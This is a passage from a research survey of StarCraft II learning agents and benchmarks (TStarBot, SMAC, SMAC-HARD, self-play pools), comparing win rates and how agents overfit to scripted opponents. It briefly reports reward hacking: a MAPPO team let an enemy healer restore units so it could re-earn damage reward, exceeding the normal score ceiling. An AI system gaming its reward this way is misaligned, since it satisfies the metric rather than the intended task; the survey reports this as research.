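Tencent's learning agent, TStarBot1, played Zerg against Zerg on Abyssal Reef, a full-size tournament map. Sun and colleagues wrote its 165 macro-actions by hand instead of extracting them from recordings. Thirteen put up buildings, 22 produce units, 27 research upgrades, 3 manage resources, and the other 100 are combat orders. The researchers divided the map into nine zones, added a tenth for the whole map, and wrote one attack order for each combination of starting zone and target zone. To speed up learning in the experiments, they kept only three of the combat orders, which left the network 68 actions to choose from.

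The code behind these actions contains a lot of expertise. When the network chooses to build a Roach Warren, the building that unlocks a soldier called the Roach, the code picks a random worker and a random valid location, because neither choice matters much. The code also has a complete list of the requirements for every unit and building, and it blocks any action whose requirements the agent has not yet met. In battle, fixed rules make each soldier fire at the nearest enemy and run away when its health is low. The network decides only which action to take next, about once every two seconds, or 300 to 1,200 times per game.

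With so much already settled, the network could learn from the result of each game alone. It started from scratch and played each training game against a level chosen with equal probability from 1, 2, 4, 6, 9 and 10. An agent that picks macro-actions at random scores 13% against level 1 and 0% against every other level, so at first the network can only have learned from games against level 1. It then learned to beat the harder levels in order. The table shows roughly how many training games it took to reach a 75% win rate against each level.

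| Opponent | Training games |
|---|---|
| Level 2 | 60,000 |
| Level 4 | 500,000 |
| Level 6 | 1.6 million |
| Level 9 | 4 million |
| Level 10 | 7 million |

The random mixture thus produced a curriculum without anyone having to decide when the agent should move up. This is wasteful because the agent keeps playing levels it already beats almost every time, but those games also make it less likely to forget how to beat those levels.

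Playing seven million games is feasible only in parallel. Tencent ran 1,920 games at once on 3,840 processor cores in 80 machines, while a single graphics processor updated the network. Training took one to two days. The Nanjing group used one machine with 48 processor threads and 4 graphics processors, and Liu and colleagues report that its 2018 agent took about 95 hours to train.

Sun and colleagues trained TStarBot1 with two standard algorithms, DDQN and PPO. DDQN estimates the return of every action and picks the one with the highest estimate. PPO, which the Nanjing group also used, adjusts the probabilities of the actions and limits the size of each adjustment. The researchers also wrote a second agent, TStarBot2, which does not learn. It follows separate sets of rules for production, workers, scouting and fighting, including special tactics for particular types of combat unit. The table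 gives win rates in percent, counting a draw as half a win, over 200 games per level for TStarBot1 and 100 for TStarBot2.

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TStarBot1, DDQN | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 95 | 98 | 97 | 99 | 96 | 72 |
| TStarBot1, PPO | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 90 | 99 | 97 | 81 |
| TStarBot2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 98 | 90 |

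The PPO version's training mixture did not include levels 3, 5, 7 or 8. The agent still won at least 99% of its games against levels 3, 5 and 8, but its win rate dipped at level 7.

### Hand-written knowledge and human opponents

TStarBot2 won 90% of its games against level 10, the hardest built-in AI, without any learning, so beating that level does not by itself show that an agent has learned much. Learning did matter for TStarBot1, because choosing randomly among the same macro-actions won no games at level 2 or above. The macro-actions were coded to carry out individual steps competently, and TStarBot1 learned when and in what order to use them.

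Liu and colleagues argue in the 2022 paper that the Nanjing agent relied on less human knowledge than TStarBot1, since its macro-actions came from recordings rather than from programmers. It certainly needed far less computing power, but whether it used less human knowledge is less clear. The recordings are also expert knowledge, and the reward steered the agent towards the experts' numbers of units and buildings. The researchers also chose its two types of soldier, ruled out a second base and, in two of the three versions, told the army where to look for the enemy. On a small map with one base and only basic soldiers, an early attack is almost the only good plan.

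TStarBot2 has the better record against levels 7 and 10 of the built-in AI, but TStarBot1 beat it in every game of an informal test. TStarBot1 usually opens with a rush of Zerglings, fast soldiers that need few resources and are available early in the game, and TStarBot2 has no defence against this. The built-in AI has several preset strategies, but none of them revealed this weakness, since TStarBot2 won at least 90% of its games at every level.

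In another informal test, TStarBot1 won one of three games against human Platinum players and one of eight against Diamond players. Forum users had placed the level 10 built-in AI between Platinum and Diamond. If that ranking held in every respect, an agent that beats level 10 in more than 70% of games should have won most of these eleven games, but it won two. Sun and colleagues report that it lost consistently once a player had noticed its preference for the Zergling rush. The built-in AI doesn't adapt to an opponent's habits, so the agent had no reason to learn a second plan.

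They suggest two causes for this lack of variety. The built-in AI has far fewer strategies than human players do. The agent also explored too little, because advanced units require a long chain of purchases that random trial rarely completes. They propose self-play as a promising remedy, although it would mainly address the first cause. Tencent later pursued self-play with TStarBot-X.

### A practice game and a harder start

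In a 2019 paper, Liu and colleagues in the Nanjing group looked for a better curriculum because the built-in levels are unevenly spaced, with level 3 much harder than level 2. They wrote a simplified version of StarCraft II, which they call a thought-game, and moved the easy stages of training there. Each step represents 9 seconds of the real game. The two bases lie at opposite ends of a line, armies advance one square per step, and when they meet, each side takes losses according to the other's total firepower. The opponent is a dummy that receives new soldiers at set intervals and attacks once it has more than 50. The researchers can make it harder just by adding soldiers faster, and the agent moves up a level whenever it wins 95% of its games.

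They then copied the trained network into the real game and continued at level 7. It won about half its games from the start, compared with 3% for random play, so it had plenty of wins to learn from. With the game's result as its only reward, it reached a 99% win rate after 1.08 hours of training in total. After further training up through the cheating levels, an agent won 95%, 94% and 90% of its games against levels 8, 9 and 10. Much of the hand-written knowledge had moved from the reward into the practice game, which took three programmers and a StarCraft expert three days to write.

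The result also depended on the race and the map. Playing Protoss against Terran, the agent won 99% of its games against the level 7 (Elite) bot on both Simple64 and Abyssal Reef. It won only 69% playing Zerg against Zerg on Abyssal Reef, the setting used for TStarBot1. A claim that such an agent beats the Elite bot is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the races, the map and the permitted units.

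In the 2019 paper, the agent that had trained up to level 7 also played people on Simple64, beating a novice 5–0 and a Gold player 4–1. This fits the usual estimate that the Elite bot plays at about Gold level, but the terms favoured the agent. The humans had agreed not to block the entrance to their base with buildings, because the agent had never met an opponent that did so. Blocking the entrance is an obvious way to stop an early rush.

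By 2022, the group no longer needed to start with easy levels. Liu and colleagues trained a new agent from scratch against the cheating levels, with a third layer of networks and only the result as reward, and it won 96%, 97% and 94% of its games against levels 8 to 10. The 2018 agent had won 74%, 71% and 43% without having trained on those levels, so the gain partly reflects practice against the test opponents. The success of training from scratch is more surprising, because it had failed earlier against the weaker level 7. Liu and colleagues found that both the simple reward and the fresh start made training more stable, because the interdependent networks no longer had to adapt behavior they had already learned to opponents that choose their strategies at random. The 2018 failure was therefore specific to that agent and does not show that learning has to begin with weak opponents.

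### A yardstick for language models

Since then, researchers who test language models have done much of the work against the built-in AI. In *SC2Arena and StarEvolve*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the game to the model as text and accept its commands in a fixed written format. Their benchmark, SC2Arena, supports all three races and the full set of basic commands instead of macro-actions. In their agent, StarEvolve, a planner writes an order such as "Build a Barracks", an executor turns it into commands, and verifiers send faulty orders back for correction.

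With a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, StarEvolve won 55% of 60 games against level 7. Without the planner and the verifiers, the same model won 2%. The researchers then trained the model further on decisions from won games, keeping those followed by the most growth in the economy and the army over the next 30 seconds, and the win rate rose to 73%. Like the Nanjing group's reward for units and buildings, this selection uses results that come sooner after a decision than the end of the game.

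Because the names of the difficulty levels are confusing, one of Shen and colleagues' comparisons understates the progress. Playing Protoss against Zerg, the improved StarEvolve won 95% of 20 games against the built-in AI at level 7, which they call VeryHard. They compare this with 8% for an earlier agent that used GPT-3.5, also against "VeryHard". But Ma and colleagues, whose first author also led the work on the earlier agent, place that result at level 6, which is a weaker opponent.

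Progress also depends heavily on the components added to the model. In *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026), the model Qwen3-8B won no games against level 7 on its own. It won 20% with a world model, a second network that predicts how the game will develop, and 35% when it also had summaries of its past observations.

Some of these agents win without a rush. With GPT-6 as the planner, Ma and colleagues' agent won two games against level 7, and in both it expanded to a second base within three minutes. In all four of its wins against levels 5 to 7, it first attacked after more than seven minutes. In the game it lost to level 8, the agent never attacked, and after five minutes its army was worth 900 in resources while the opponent's was worth 1,525. The wins cost about $3.71 each in model fees, whereas a trained network like TStarBot1's costs almost nothing to run.

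Another approach uses the language model only before the game. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave coding agents a description of StarCraft II, access to the game and an empty file. Each agent had to write a program that plays without further help from the model, and it could test its drafts without limit against one level of the built-in AI. This is also learning by trial and error against a script, but the agent rewrites code instead of adjusting weights. One agent had the same problem as the Nanjing combat network. Its program's army wandered about with no record of where the enemy's buildings were, so it won one game only just before the time limit. The agent found the cause, added a systematic search of the map, and won the rematch in a third of the time.

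Huang and Xiao tested the finished programs in 16 games on maps and starting conditions the agents had not seen. Against the Elite bot, programs written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 won no games, those by the newer Claude Fable 5 won 59% of their games on average, and three by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 12, 16 and 16 games. At level 10, Fable 5's programs won no games, while Astra's won 16, 5 and 12. The level an agent practised against made a large difference. The programs Astra wrote while practising against the Elite bot won at most one game in six against level 10, whereas the best one it wrote while practising against level 10 won 59 of 60 games across all ten levels. Level 10 is the hardest, so games against the built-in AI can no longer show which of two programs this strong is better.

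## What agents learn from a scripted enemy that never changes

The Nanjing agent and TStarBot1 both beat the built-in AI with an early rush, but their results don't show how much of that skill depended on the particular script they trained against. Two other lines of work examine this more directly. A small full-game project tested its agents on races and levels they had not met in training. Researchers using a popular set of small StarCraft II battles found out what the enemy's script does and then replaced it.

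### A rush learned from one weak opponent

Opanowicz built a full-game agent for a bachelor's thesis at the University of Wrocław. It plays Protoss on a single map, and one network makes all its decisions. Training took about ten days on one PC with one graphics card, and most of that time went into supervised learning from about 18,000 human games. Three versions of the resulting agent then trained by reinforcement learning against the built-in AI. They earned a reward for the result of each game and much smaller rewards for collecting resources and destroying enemy units and buildings.

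The first version trained only against the Easy AI (level 2) playing Zerg. It learned to build several Gateways (the buildings that produce basic Protoss infantry), quickly train about ten Zealots, and send them at the enemy in small waves. The other two versions trained against a mix of the Easy and Medium AIs (levels 2 and 3). They also start with many Gateways, but then add workers, bases, flying units and defensive buildings.

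The table shows how many games out of 100 each agent won against Protoss, Terran and Zerg, in that order. Draws and games longer than 60 minutes count as losses. Opanowicz calls level 5 "Hard".

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised agent | 63, 61, 66 | 18, 17, 25 | 0, 0, 5 |
| Trained on Easy Zerg | 91, 99, 96 | 21, 83, 47 | 3, 17, 24 |
| Trained on the mix, version 1 | 93, 98, 95 | 39, 68, 61 | 4, 13, 11 |
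| Trained on the mix, version 2 | 98, 98, 98 | 54, 72, 66 | 1, 6, 5 |

At the Easy level, the agent trained only on Zerg did about as well against the other two races. At the Medium level, its results ranged from 83 wins against Terran to 21 against Protoss. The supervised agent had already won 18 games against Medium Protoss, so reinforcement learning added almost nothing there. The agent improved most against Terran, a race it had never faced during reinforcement learning. Opanowicz suspects this is because Terran has no close-range soldiers and the built-in AI controls its ranged soldiers too poorly to stop a Zealot rush. If so, the agent's plan relied on a weakness that only some opponents have, and its training could not have taught it which ones.

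The agents that trained on the mix were more even. Their wins against the Medium AI ranged from 39 to 68 for one version and from 54 to 72 for the other, though both had practised at that level. The order reversed against the Hard AI, which none of the three agents had practised against. The agent trained on Easy Zerg won 44 of its 300 games, compared with 28 and 12 for the other two, so the narrowest training produced the plan that worked best against the strongest opponent tested. The Nanjing group had also found that a Zealot rush did better than a slower plan against high levels. Specialising in one opponent makes an agent's results against others hard to predict, but it doesn't necessarily make the agent weaker against all of them.

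It is also uncertain whether the opponents caused these differences, because the training methods differed too. The first agent kept imitating human games during reinforcement learning. The other two received a penalty whenever their action probabilities moved away from those of the supervised agent, which may have kept their play closer to that of humans. Opanowicz thinks the first agent probably developed the most unusual strategy because it lacked this penalty.

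The first agent also had a lower discount factor, 0.995 compared with 0.999 for the others. At 0.995, a win 1,000 decisions away counts for 0.7% of an immediate one, compared with 37% at 0.999. This gave the first agent a stronger incentive to attack early, whoever it played. Training all three agents with the same method would have settled the question, but the first method worked properly only against Easy opponents.

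### An enemy with a single order

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced SMAC, a set of short battles without bases or an economy. Each unit on the learning side is a separate agent that sees only its surroundings and can't send messages to the others. It can move in four directions, stop, or attack an enemy within range. The team shares one reward for damage, kills and victory. Each map starts with the same units in the same places. Most map names describe the two sides. In 10m_vs_11m, for example, ten Marines fight eleven.

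QMIX and MAPPO are two of the strongest algorithms on SMAC. QMIX estimates the value of each soldier's actions and combines these estimates into one for the team. MAPPO is a version of PPO for several agents.

Researchers who use SMAC commonly set the enemy to level 7, which *AIR* (2024) describes as the highest difficulty. In *SMAClite*, Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023) doubted that this setting did anything, because the enemy units behaved so simply. They were writing a free copy of SMAC that runs without StarCraft II, so they needed to know exactly what the enemy does. On three SMAC maps, they had the learning side act at random with a fixed random seed and changed only the level of the AI. The rewards were identical to at least ten decimal places. When they removed the AI player from the game, the enemy units still behaved the same way.

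Michalski and colleagues concluded that the built-in AI never gives the enemy units in SMAC any orders. Each map file contains one order, which sends those units towards a point, usually the learning team's starting position, and has them attack whatever they meet on the way. The game's automatic targeting then picks their targets. A SMAC result "at level 7" therefore doesn't involve the Elite bot that full-game agents face at the same setting.

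*SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes how learning teams exploit the enemy's fixed script. If the enemy units reach their destination without noticing anyone, they get stuck there. Many teams learn to hide first and then attack the stranded units one by one, particularly on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where the enemy has an extra Zealot. In 2m_vs_1z, two Marines face a Zealot that turns on whichever Marine is shooting at it, so they take turns shooting and the Zealot keeps changing targets.

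The reward can also have loopholes. On a map where the enemy has a healer, a MAPPO team that Michalski and colleagues trained in SMAClite killed the healer last. It stopped shooting at wounded enemies so that the healer could restore them, then earned the reward for damaging them again. Its average score was 24.6, on a scale that should normally end at 20. Other teams learned tactics that human players would recognise as sound. Zealots formed a line across a narrow passage so that a larger group of Zerglings could not surround them, and wounded soldiers stepped back behind healthy ones.

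### Winning without looking

An enemy that follows one order from a fixed starting position does nearly the same thing in every battle. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, tested whether a team could win by memorising a sequence of moves. They trained agents that received only their own identity number and the current time step. These agents couldn't see allies or enemies, so they could learn only which action to take at each time step.

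MAPPO teams that could not see the battlefield did as well as teams that could on four maps, including 2s3z and 3s5z. They did worse on many others but still won often. There were only four maps where neither MAPPO nor QMIX could learn a good timetable of actions.

This does not prove that ordinary SMAC agents ignore what they see, and over all maps the teams that could see the battle did clearly better. But Ellis and colleagues could also predict the value estimates of normally trained QMIX teams from the time step alone, with an error of 5 to 10% for most of a battle. A high win rate on SMAC is therefore weak evidence that a team can react to its enemy.

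Before each battle, the new benchmark, SMACv2, picks units at random from three types per race and places them at random. In some battles the two sides start in mirrored positions, and in others the learning team starts in the middle with enemies on four sides. SMACv2 also gives each unit type its true attack and sight ranges, with a minimum attack range for close fighters, whereas SMAC used the same values for all types.

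Blind teams could no longer learn a good policy on any map. After 10 million training steps, QMIX and MAPPO won roughly half their battles on maps where both sides had the same number of units, and very few when their 20 units faced 23.

However, the enemy's behaviour in SMACv2 still comes from the map file, so a team faces new situations but not new opponents. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws the same distinction, but keeps the battle fixed and varies several aspects of the enemy's behaviour.

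### Replacing the script

SMAC-HARD, the benchmark by Deng and colleagues, switches off the order in the map file and runs the enemy from editable Python scripts. One language model planned strategies for both sides, others turned the plans into scripts, and another suggested improvements after simulated battles. The benchmark can pick among several scripts at random, with equal probabilities unless the user changes them. It also gives the enemy side the same observations and actions as the learning side, so a second learning team can play that side. Deng and colleagues offer this interface for research on self-play but report no self-play results.

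A small initial trial on 10m_vs_11m used two enemy scripts. In one, the enemy shoots at the nearest Marine, and in the other, it shoots at the weakest. When QMIX and MAPPO trained against either script alone, they won all or nearly all their battles within 2 million steps. When the enemy used one of the two scripts at random, QMIX won 36.9% of its battles and MAPPO won 39.4%.

The two scripts call for opposite reactions. If the enemy shoots at the nearest target, a wounded Marine should retreat. If it shoots at the weakest, the wounded Marine should move forward and draw fire so the others can shoot undisturbed. Against the mixture, a team has to work out which script it is facing during the battle.

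A random mixture of scripts is still a fixed opponent, so the low scores in this trial show that the best response was harder to learn, which is a different problem from overfitting to one script. Deng and colleagues' main experiments, which compared five algorithms, make it possible to separate these two problems. QMIX, QPLEX and LDSA estimate the values of actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO adjust the policy directly. The table gives average win rates in percent, calculated from their results on 23 maps.

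| Algorithm | Trained and tested on SMAC's enemy, 2 million steps | Trained and tested on mixed scripts, 2 million steps | Trained and tested on mixed scripts, 10 million steps | Trained on SMAC's enemy for 10 million steps, tested on mixed scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 78 | 38 | 58 | 12 |
| MAPPO | 76 | 42 | 57 | 11 |
| LDSA | 87 | 40 | 59 | not tested |
| QPLEX | 65 | 31 | 33 | 8 |
| HAPPO | 73 | 26 | 37 | 5 |

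With the same amount of training, every algorithm lost about half or more of its win rate when the mixed scripts replaced the usual enemy. Longer training recovered part of the loss for most of them. QPLEX gained little on average, and on the easiest map, three Marines against three, its win rate fell from 99.6% after 2 million steps to 4.4% after 10 million. Deng and colleagues warn that the more variable results against mixed opponents can destabilise algorithms that use attention, a mechanism for weighting inputs, even after they have learned to win.

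The last column shows the results against unseen scripts. On 12 of the 23 maps, none of the four algorithms won a single battle. Some of these zeros only mean that the new scripts are stronger. In 2m_vs_1z, for example, the new Zealot chases one Marine and ignores the other. To win, the chased Marine would have to keep running with great precision while the other shoots, and no algorithm won there even after 10 million steps of practice against the new scripts.

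A fairer comparison is between teams that used the same algorithm for the same number of steps but trained against different enemies. With QMIX, teams trained against the mixed scripts won 58% of their games, while those trained against SMAC's enemy won 12%. Both groups faced the same test opponents, so the strength of the scripts can't explain the difference. On the map MMM, QMIX won 99% of its games after training against the scripts and none without that training.

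The exceptions come from a set of three battles in which three Stalkers fight three, four or five Zealots. Stalkers shoot from a distance and are faster, so their best tactic is kiting, which means shooting, stepping back and shooting again. Against three Zealots running the usual script, a team can also win by standing and shooting. Against five it has to kite, and kiting works just as well against Zealots with a different script. On the unseen scripts, QMIX won 34% of games against three Zealots and 53% against five, while QPLEX won 36% and 86%.

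HAPPO instead fell from 37% to 0%, but it had won only 21% of its battles against five ordinary Zealots after 2 million steps, so it may never have learned to kite well. This suggests that agents learn transferable skills from a fixed opponent if it is too strong to beat with tricks or careless play.

The teams trained on the mixed scripts may have specialised too. Deng and colleagues tested them only against the scripts they had practised on, so the 58% doesn't show how they would do against a third set.

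### Later results on SMAC-HARD

*MARPO* (Wu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports newer scores on six of the maps. Its algorithm, also called MARPO, modifies MAPPO so that each update also takes the agent's next action into account, and adjusts the limit on policy changes during training. The table compares win rates in percent after 10 million steps. Wu and colleagues average theirs over the last 2 million steps.

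| Map | QMIX, Deng and colleagues | QMIX, Wu and colleagues | MAPPO, Deng and colleagues | MAPPO, Wu and colleagues | MARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| 3s5z | 36 | 35 | 72 | 71 | 87 |
| 2s_vs_1sc | 76 | 61 | 84 | 85 | 95 |
| 3s_vs_4z | 79 | 76 | 99 | 98 | 97 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 68 | 65 | 57 | 53 | 74 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 79 | 70 | 97 | 97 | 97 |

MARPO makes clear progress on 3s5z and 10m_vs_11m, but it still loses about a quarter of its battles on 10m_vs_11m. The selection also leaves out the maps where the earlier algorithms did worst, such as 27m_vs_30m and 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

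*Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jo, Lee and Han, 2026) describes another approach. Its method learns the second-best and third-best joint actions as well as the best one and keeps trying them during training, so the team can switch quickly if the value estimates change. Jo and colleagues report that it beat every algorithm they compared it with on three SMAC-HARD maps with mixed opponents.

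*SLICR* (Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets the team's behaviour depend on an estimate of the opponent's strategy, which the team forms from its own limited observations. The paper extends SMAC-HARD with opponents that had themselves learned to play, using several algorithms to make them diverse. The largest improvement over an earlier method of modelling opponents across three benchmarks was 90%, but two of those benchmarks have nothing to do with StarCraft.

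Some evidence also suggests that varied opponents are better to train against. *StarCraft+* (2025) trained eight algorithms in three ways: against SMAC's usual enemy, against one other learning algorithm, and against a mixture of learning algorithms. More varied opponents improved performance in most cases.

### Why researchers still use fixed opponents

Despite these weaknesses, SMAC remains in wide use, and *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls it a standard testbed. One reason is that a student with one PC can devote nearly all its computing power to the learning agent. Because SMAC's enemy follows a single order, Michalski and colleagues could also reproduce it outside the game, in SMAClite. SMAClite needs about 100 MB of memory, compared with 600 MB for SMAC, and its faster version cuts the time per step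 by 17 to 51%, depending on the map. Each of the team's training runs used a single processor core for at most 48 hours.

Scripts also make experiments repeatable. Michalski and colleagues could rule out any influence of the AI level only because the same seed gave the same results to the tenth decimal place. If the opponent had also been learning, they would have had to run many battles and compare averages.

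Finally, results from different groups are comparable, at least in principle. In the table above, most of the scores that two groups obtained for the same algorithm are within five points of each other. One exception is LDSA, which the table leaves out. It won 44% of games on 2s_vs_1sc in one paper and 94% in the other.

Despite the similar name, the "SMAC-Hard+" maps on which Jo and colleagues report an average win rate of 73% are unrelated to SMAC-HARD. They are difficult maps from the original SMAC, with the original enemy. Agents can also get quite different results against a close copy of a fixed opponent. A team of agents that reached the full score of 20 on 3s5z in SMAClite scored only 9 when Michalski and colleagues moved it to SMAC, although the enemy follows the same kind of order in both. The two environments differ in details such as attack animations and how units avoid each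 other.

Tests against a fixed opponent are equally repeatable and comparable whether or not the agent trained against it. An agent also can't have fitted its tactics to an opponent it has never met. SMAC-HARD tests agents against scripts they haven't seen, and DeepMind also used fixed opponents to compare versions of AlphaStar.

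## An early agent trained on its own snapshots and tested on the built-in AI

TStarBot1 and the Nanjing agent trained against the same built-in AI that they were later tested on. In *Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2018) instead trained their agent against its own snapshots and a few simple scripted agents. It played the built-in AI only in the final tests, so any wins there could not have come from learning how that particular script plays.

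### Learned and scripted modules

The agent plays Zerg against Zerg on Abyssal Reef, the same setting as TStarBot1. It has five modules, only two of which are trained with reinforcement learning.

| Module | Task | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Build order | choose what to produce | learned, after a scripted opening |
| Tactics | choose where to send the army | learned |
| Worker management | keep every mine fully staffed | scripted |
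| Micromanagement | control units in battle | scripted |
| Scouting | find out what the enemy has | scripted, plus a network that predicts enemy positions |

For the first two minutes, the build-order module follows a standard opening from a website for StarCraft players. After that, a network picks a unit or building to produce every 5 seconds, based on the agent's resources and the numbers of its buildings and of both sides' units. For most units it also picks a quantity, from 1 to 16. Hand-written code blocks orders the agent lacks the resources for and constructs any building that a chosen unit requires. Every 10 seconds, the tactics network uses small maps of both armies to pick one point, and the whole army goes there.

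Lee and colleagues switched off the fog of war during training, so both networks always received full information about what the enemy had. In tests with the fog on, the scouting module sent out flying units called Overlords and estimated what they did not see.

### The opponent pool

The researchers added a snapshot of the agent to a pool after every 3 million decisions. Before each game, they drew an opponent from the pool uniformly at random. This method is fictitious self-play in the loose sense common in StarCraft research.

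At the start of training, the pool has no snapshots, and the first ones added will all play badly in much the same way. Lee and colleagues therefore seeded the pool with a random agent and with scripted agents made from the same modules. The scripted agents follow seven fixed build orders, each centred on a particular army, such as Zerglings, Roaches with Ravagers, or flying Mutalisks. They attack with everything once their army or total population is large enough. A new agent that faces Mutalisks in its first games has a reason to learn air defence long before any of its own snapshots builds an air force.

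With an even draw, the seeds play a smaller share of the games as snapshots accumulate. If the pool began with one agent per build order plus the random one, these eight would be the opponents in every game at first, in half the games after eight snapshots, and in a quarter after 24. The agent probably never reached 24 snapshots. At one decision every 5 seconds, the 3 million decisions between snapshots take more than 4,000 hours of game time. Lee and colleagues ran 18 parallel workers, and Liu and colleagues, in their thought-game paper, list the training time as 24 hours. If that covers all of training, each worker would have had to run the game at nearly a hundred times normal speed to produce even ten snapshots. The seeds were therefore probably a large share of the opponents throughout.

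### The wrestlers behind the sampling rule

The sampling procedure comes from *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017), an OpenAI paper on simulated bodies that compete in a 3D world. The researchers first trained pairs of agents against each other's latest version. When two four-legged "ants" learned to race this way, one became better early in training and the other never caught up. Training was more stable when each agent played randomly chosen older versions of its opponent.

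They then tested how far back to go when choosing past versions as opponents, using sumo wrestling, where each body tries to knock the other down or push it out of a ring. Each opponent was picked uniformly at random from versions δv to v, where v is the number of the latest version. A δ of 1 means only the latest version, 0.5 means the newer half, and 0 means all of them. They trained one agent with each of four settings and matched the four against each other at many points in training. The table gives the average percentage of games each agent won and lost against the other three, and the rest were draws.

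| Opponents drawn from | Humanoid won | Humanoid lost | Ant won | Ant lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25 | 53 | 34 | 41 |
| Newest fifth of the history | 40 | 40 | 36 | 42 |
| Newer half of the history | 63 | 17 | 36 | 41 |
| Whole history | 35 | 54 | 50 | 32 |

Training against only the latest version gave the fewest wins with both bodies. The ant did best with opponents from the whole history, while the humanoid did best with opponents from the newer half. With the whole history, the humanoid lost as often as with the latest version alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained ant is still a reasonable opponent in a small ring, whereas an untrained humanoid can't stand up and loses within a few steps, so an agent learns very little from playing against it.

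An untrained StarCraft II agent is surely closer to the humanoid, since random play rarely wins. The humanoid result would favour dropping the oldest opponents, but Lee and colleagues sampled opponents from the entire pool and kept a random agent in it. Their experiments compare ways of training the modules, so they don't show whether leaving out the oldest opponents would have worked better.

Bansal and colleagues also found that after very long training, agents fitted their play to one opponent and did poorly against agents from other runs. To fix this, they trained three agents together, drawing each one's opponents from the present and past versions of all three. The best of these clearly beat the best of three separately trained agents when the body was a humanoid, but the method made little difference for the ant, perhaps because separate ant runs turn out much alike. Scripted seeds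 can provide some of the same variety with less computation.

Later projects have combined these ideas. An air hockey agent in *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (2024) drew its opponents evenly from a pool of up to 25. Its developers first trained three agents with different styles, starting from a pool that held the competition's baseline agent, and then started a fourth agent's pool with snapshots of those three. The badminton agent in *ShuttleArena* (2026) at first played mostly recent snapshots, and its progress levelled off. Its developers then shifted most of the games to older snapshots and kept a small share of hand-written opponents to preserve basic play.

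### Supply as the reward

Lee and colleagues found that a reward only for winning or losing slowed training down, so they used supply instead. Supply is the game's measure of population, and every worker and soldier takes up some of it. If d_t is the agent's supply minus the enemy's at time t, the reward is the change in that difference:

r_t = d_t − d_{t−1}

An agent that loses 10 supply in a battle and destroys 16 immediately receives +6. Over a game, the rewards add up to the final difference in supply, because the intermediate values cancel out and both sides start equal. One side's gain is always the other's loss, as with the game's result.

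Unlike the running score that misled the 2017 baseline agents, the supply difference also rewards an agent for destroying enemy units. But maximizing this reward isn't the same as winning. An agent earns as much for training a worker as for killing one, and it earns less for a narrow victory than for a huge lead in a game that never ends.

### Results against the built-in AI

The table shows the percentage of games won at each level the researchers tested. The last two rows are for seed agents, which use the same hand-written modules but replace both networks with fixed rules. Each figure for the learned agent is an average over three training runs, with 100 games per run.

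| Agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, fog off | 100 | 100 | 99 | 84 | 87 | 57 | 31 |
| Learned, fog on | – | – | – | 95 | 94 | 50 | 60 |
| Fixed Roach build | 100 | 100 | 92 | 71 | 35 | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed Mutalisk build | 100 | 99 | 86 | 77 | 64 | 15 | 2 |

In the AIIDE conference version of the paper, Lee and colleagues give slightly lower figures for level 5: 86% with the fog off and 92% with it on.

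The agent did better on average with the fog on, although it had trained only with the fog off. Most of the improvement came at level 7, where the win rate nearly doubled, while at level 6 it fell slightly. The fog handicaps both sides, because the built-in AI can also see everything when the fog is off. Lee and colleagues suggest that the agent's networks work well with rough estimates, while the built-in AI depends on exact information.

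The agent also did fairly well on two maps it had not trained on. Against level 5, its win rate fell from 87% to 82% on one and 77% on the other, where starting positions vary from game to game.

The order of training mattered more than the map. In the best procedure, the build-order network first trained with scripted tactics, while the tactics network trained separately with a fixed all-Roach build. The researchers then combined the two networks and trained one at a time, keeping the other frozen. The table compares this procedure with the alternatives, again by the percent of games won with the fog off.

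| Training | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In turn, both networks pretrained | 84 | 87 | 57 | 31 |
| In turn, build order pretrained | 85 | 81 | 39 | 25 |
| In turn, tactics pretrained | 84 | 73 | 16 | 9 |
| In turn, no pretraining | 77 | 62 | 11 | 11 |
| Together, build order pretrained | 65 | 35 | 10 | 6 |
| Together, no pretraining | 41 | 21 | 4 | 5 |

The Nanjing group had the same trouble when it trained its networks simultaneously, even though its opponent was fixed. Lee and colleagues' agent also faced opponents that varied from game to game, which may explain why training both networks together worked so badly.

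### How much of the skill came from self-play

The two seed agents in the first table won at least 86% of their games at levels 1 to 3 without any learning, so the learned agent's near-perfect record there is little evidence of what self-play added. The learned agent's advantage appears from level 5 upwards. At level 6, it won 57% of its games, compared with 15% for the better of the two seed agents. Neither the hand-written modules alone nor practice against the built-in AI can explain that gap.

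Against the level 5 built-in AI, the pretrained build-order network won 67% of games with scripted tactics, only slightly more than the fixed Mutalisk build's 64%. The pretrained tactics network won 41% with a Roach build, compared with 35% for scripted tactics. The win rate reached 87% only after the two networks trained further together.

The agent also learned to adjust its army to the opponent. It usually built Zerglings, Roaches and Ravagers, but it added Hydralisks, which can shoot at flying units, when it faced Mutalisks. TStarBot1, by contrast, mostly relied on one rush. However, Lee and colleagues observed these reactions against scripted agents from the training pool, and the agent still lost a third of its games to the Mutalisk script.

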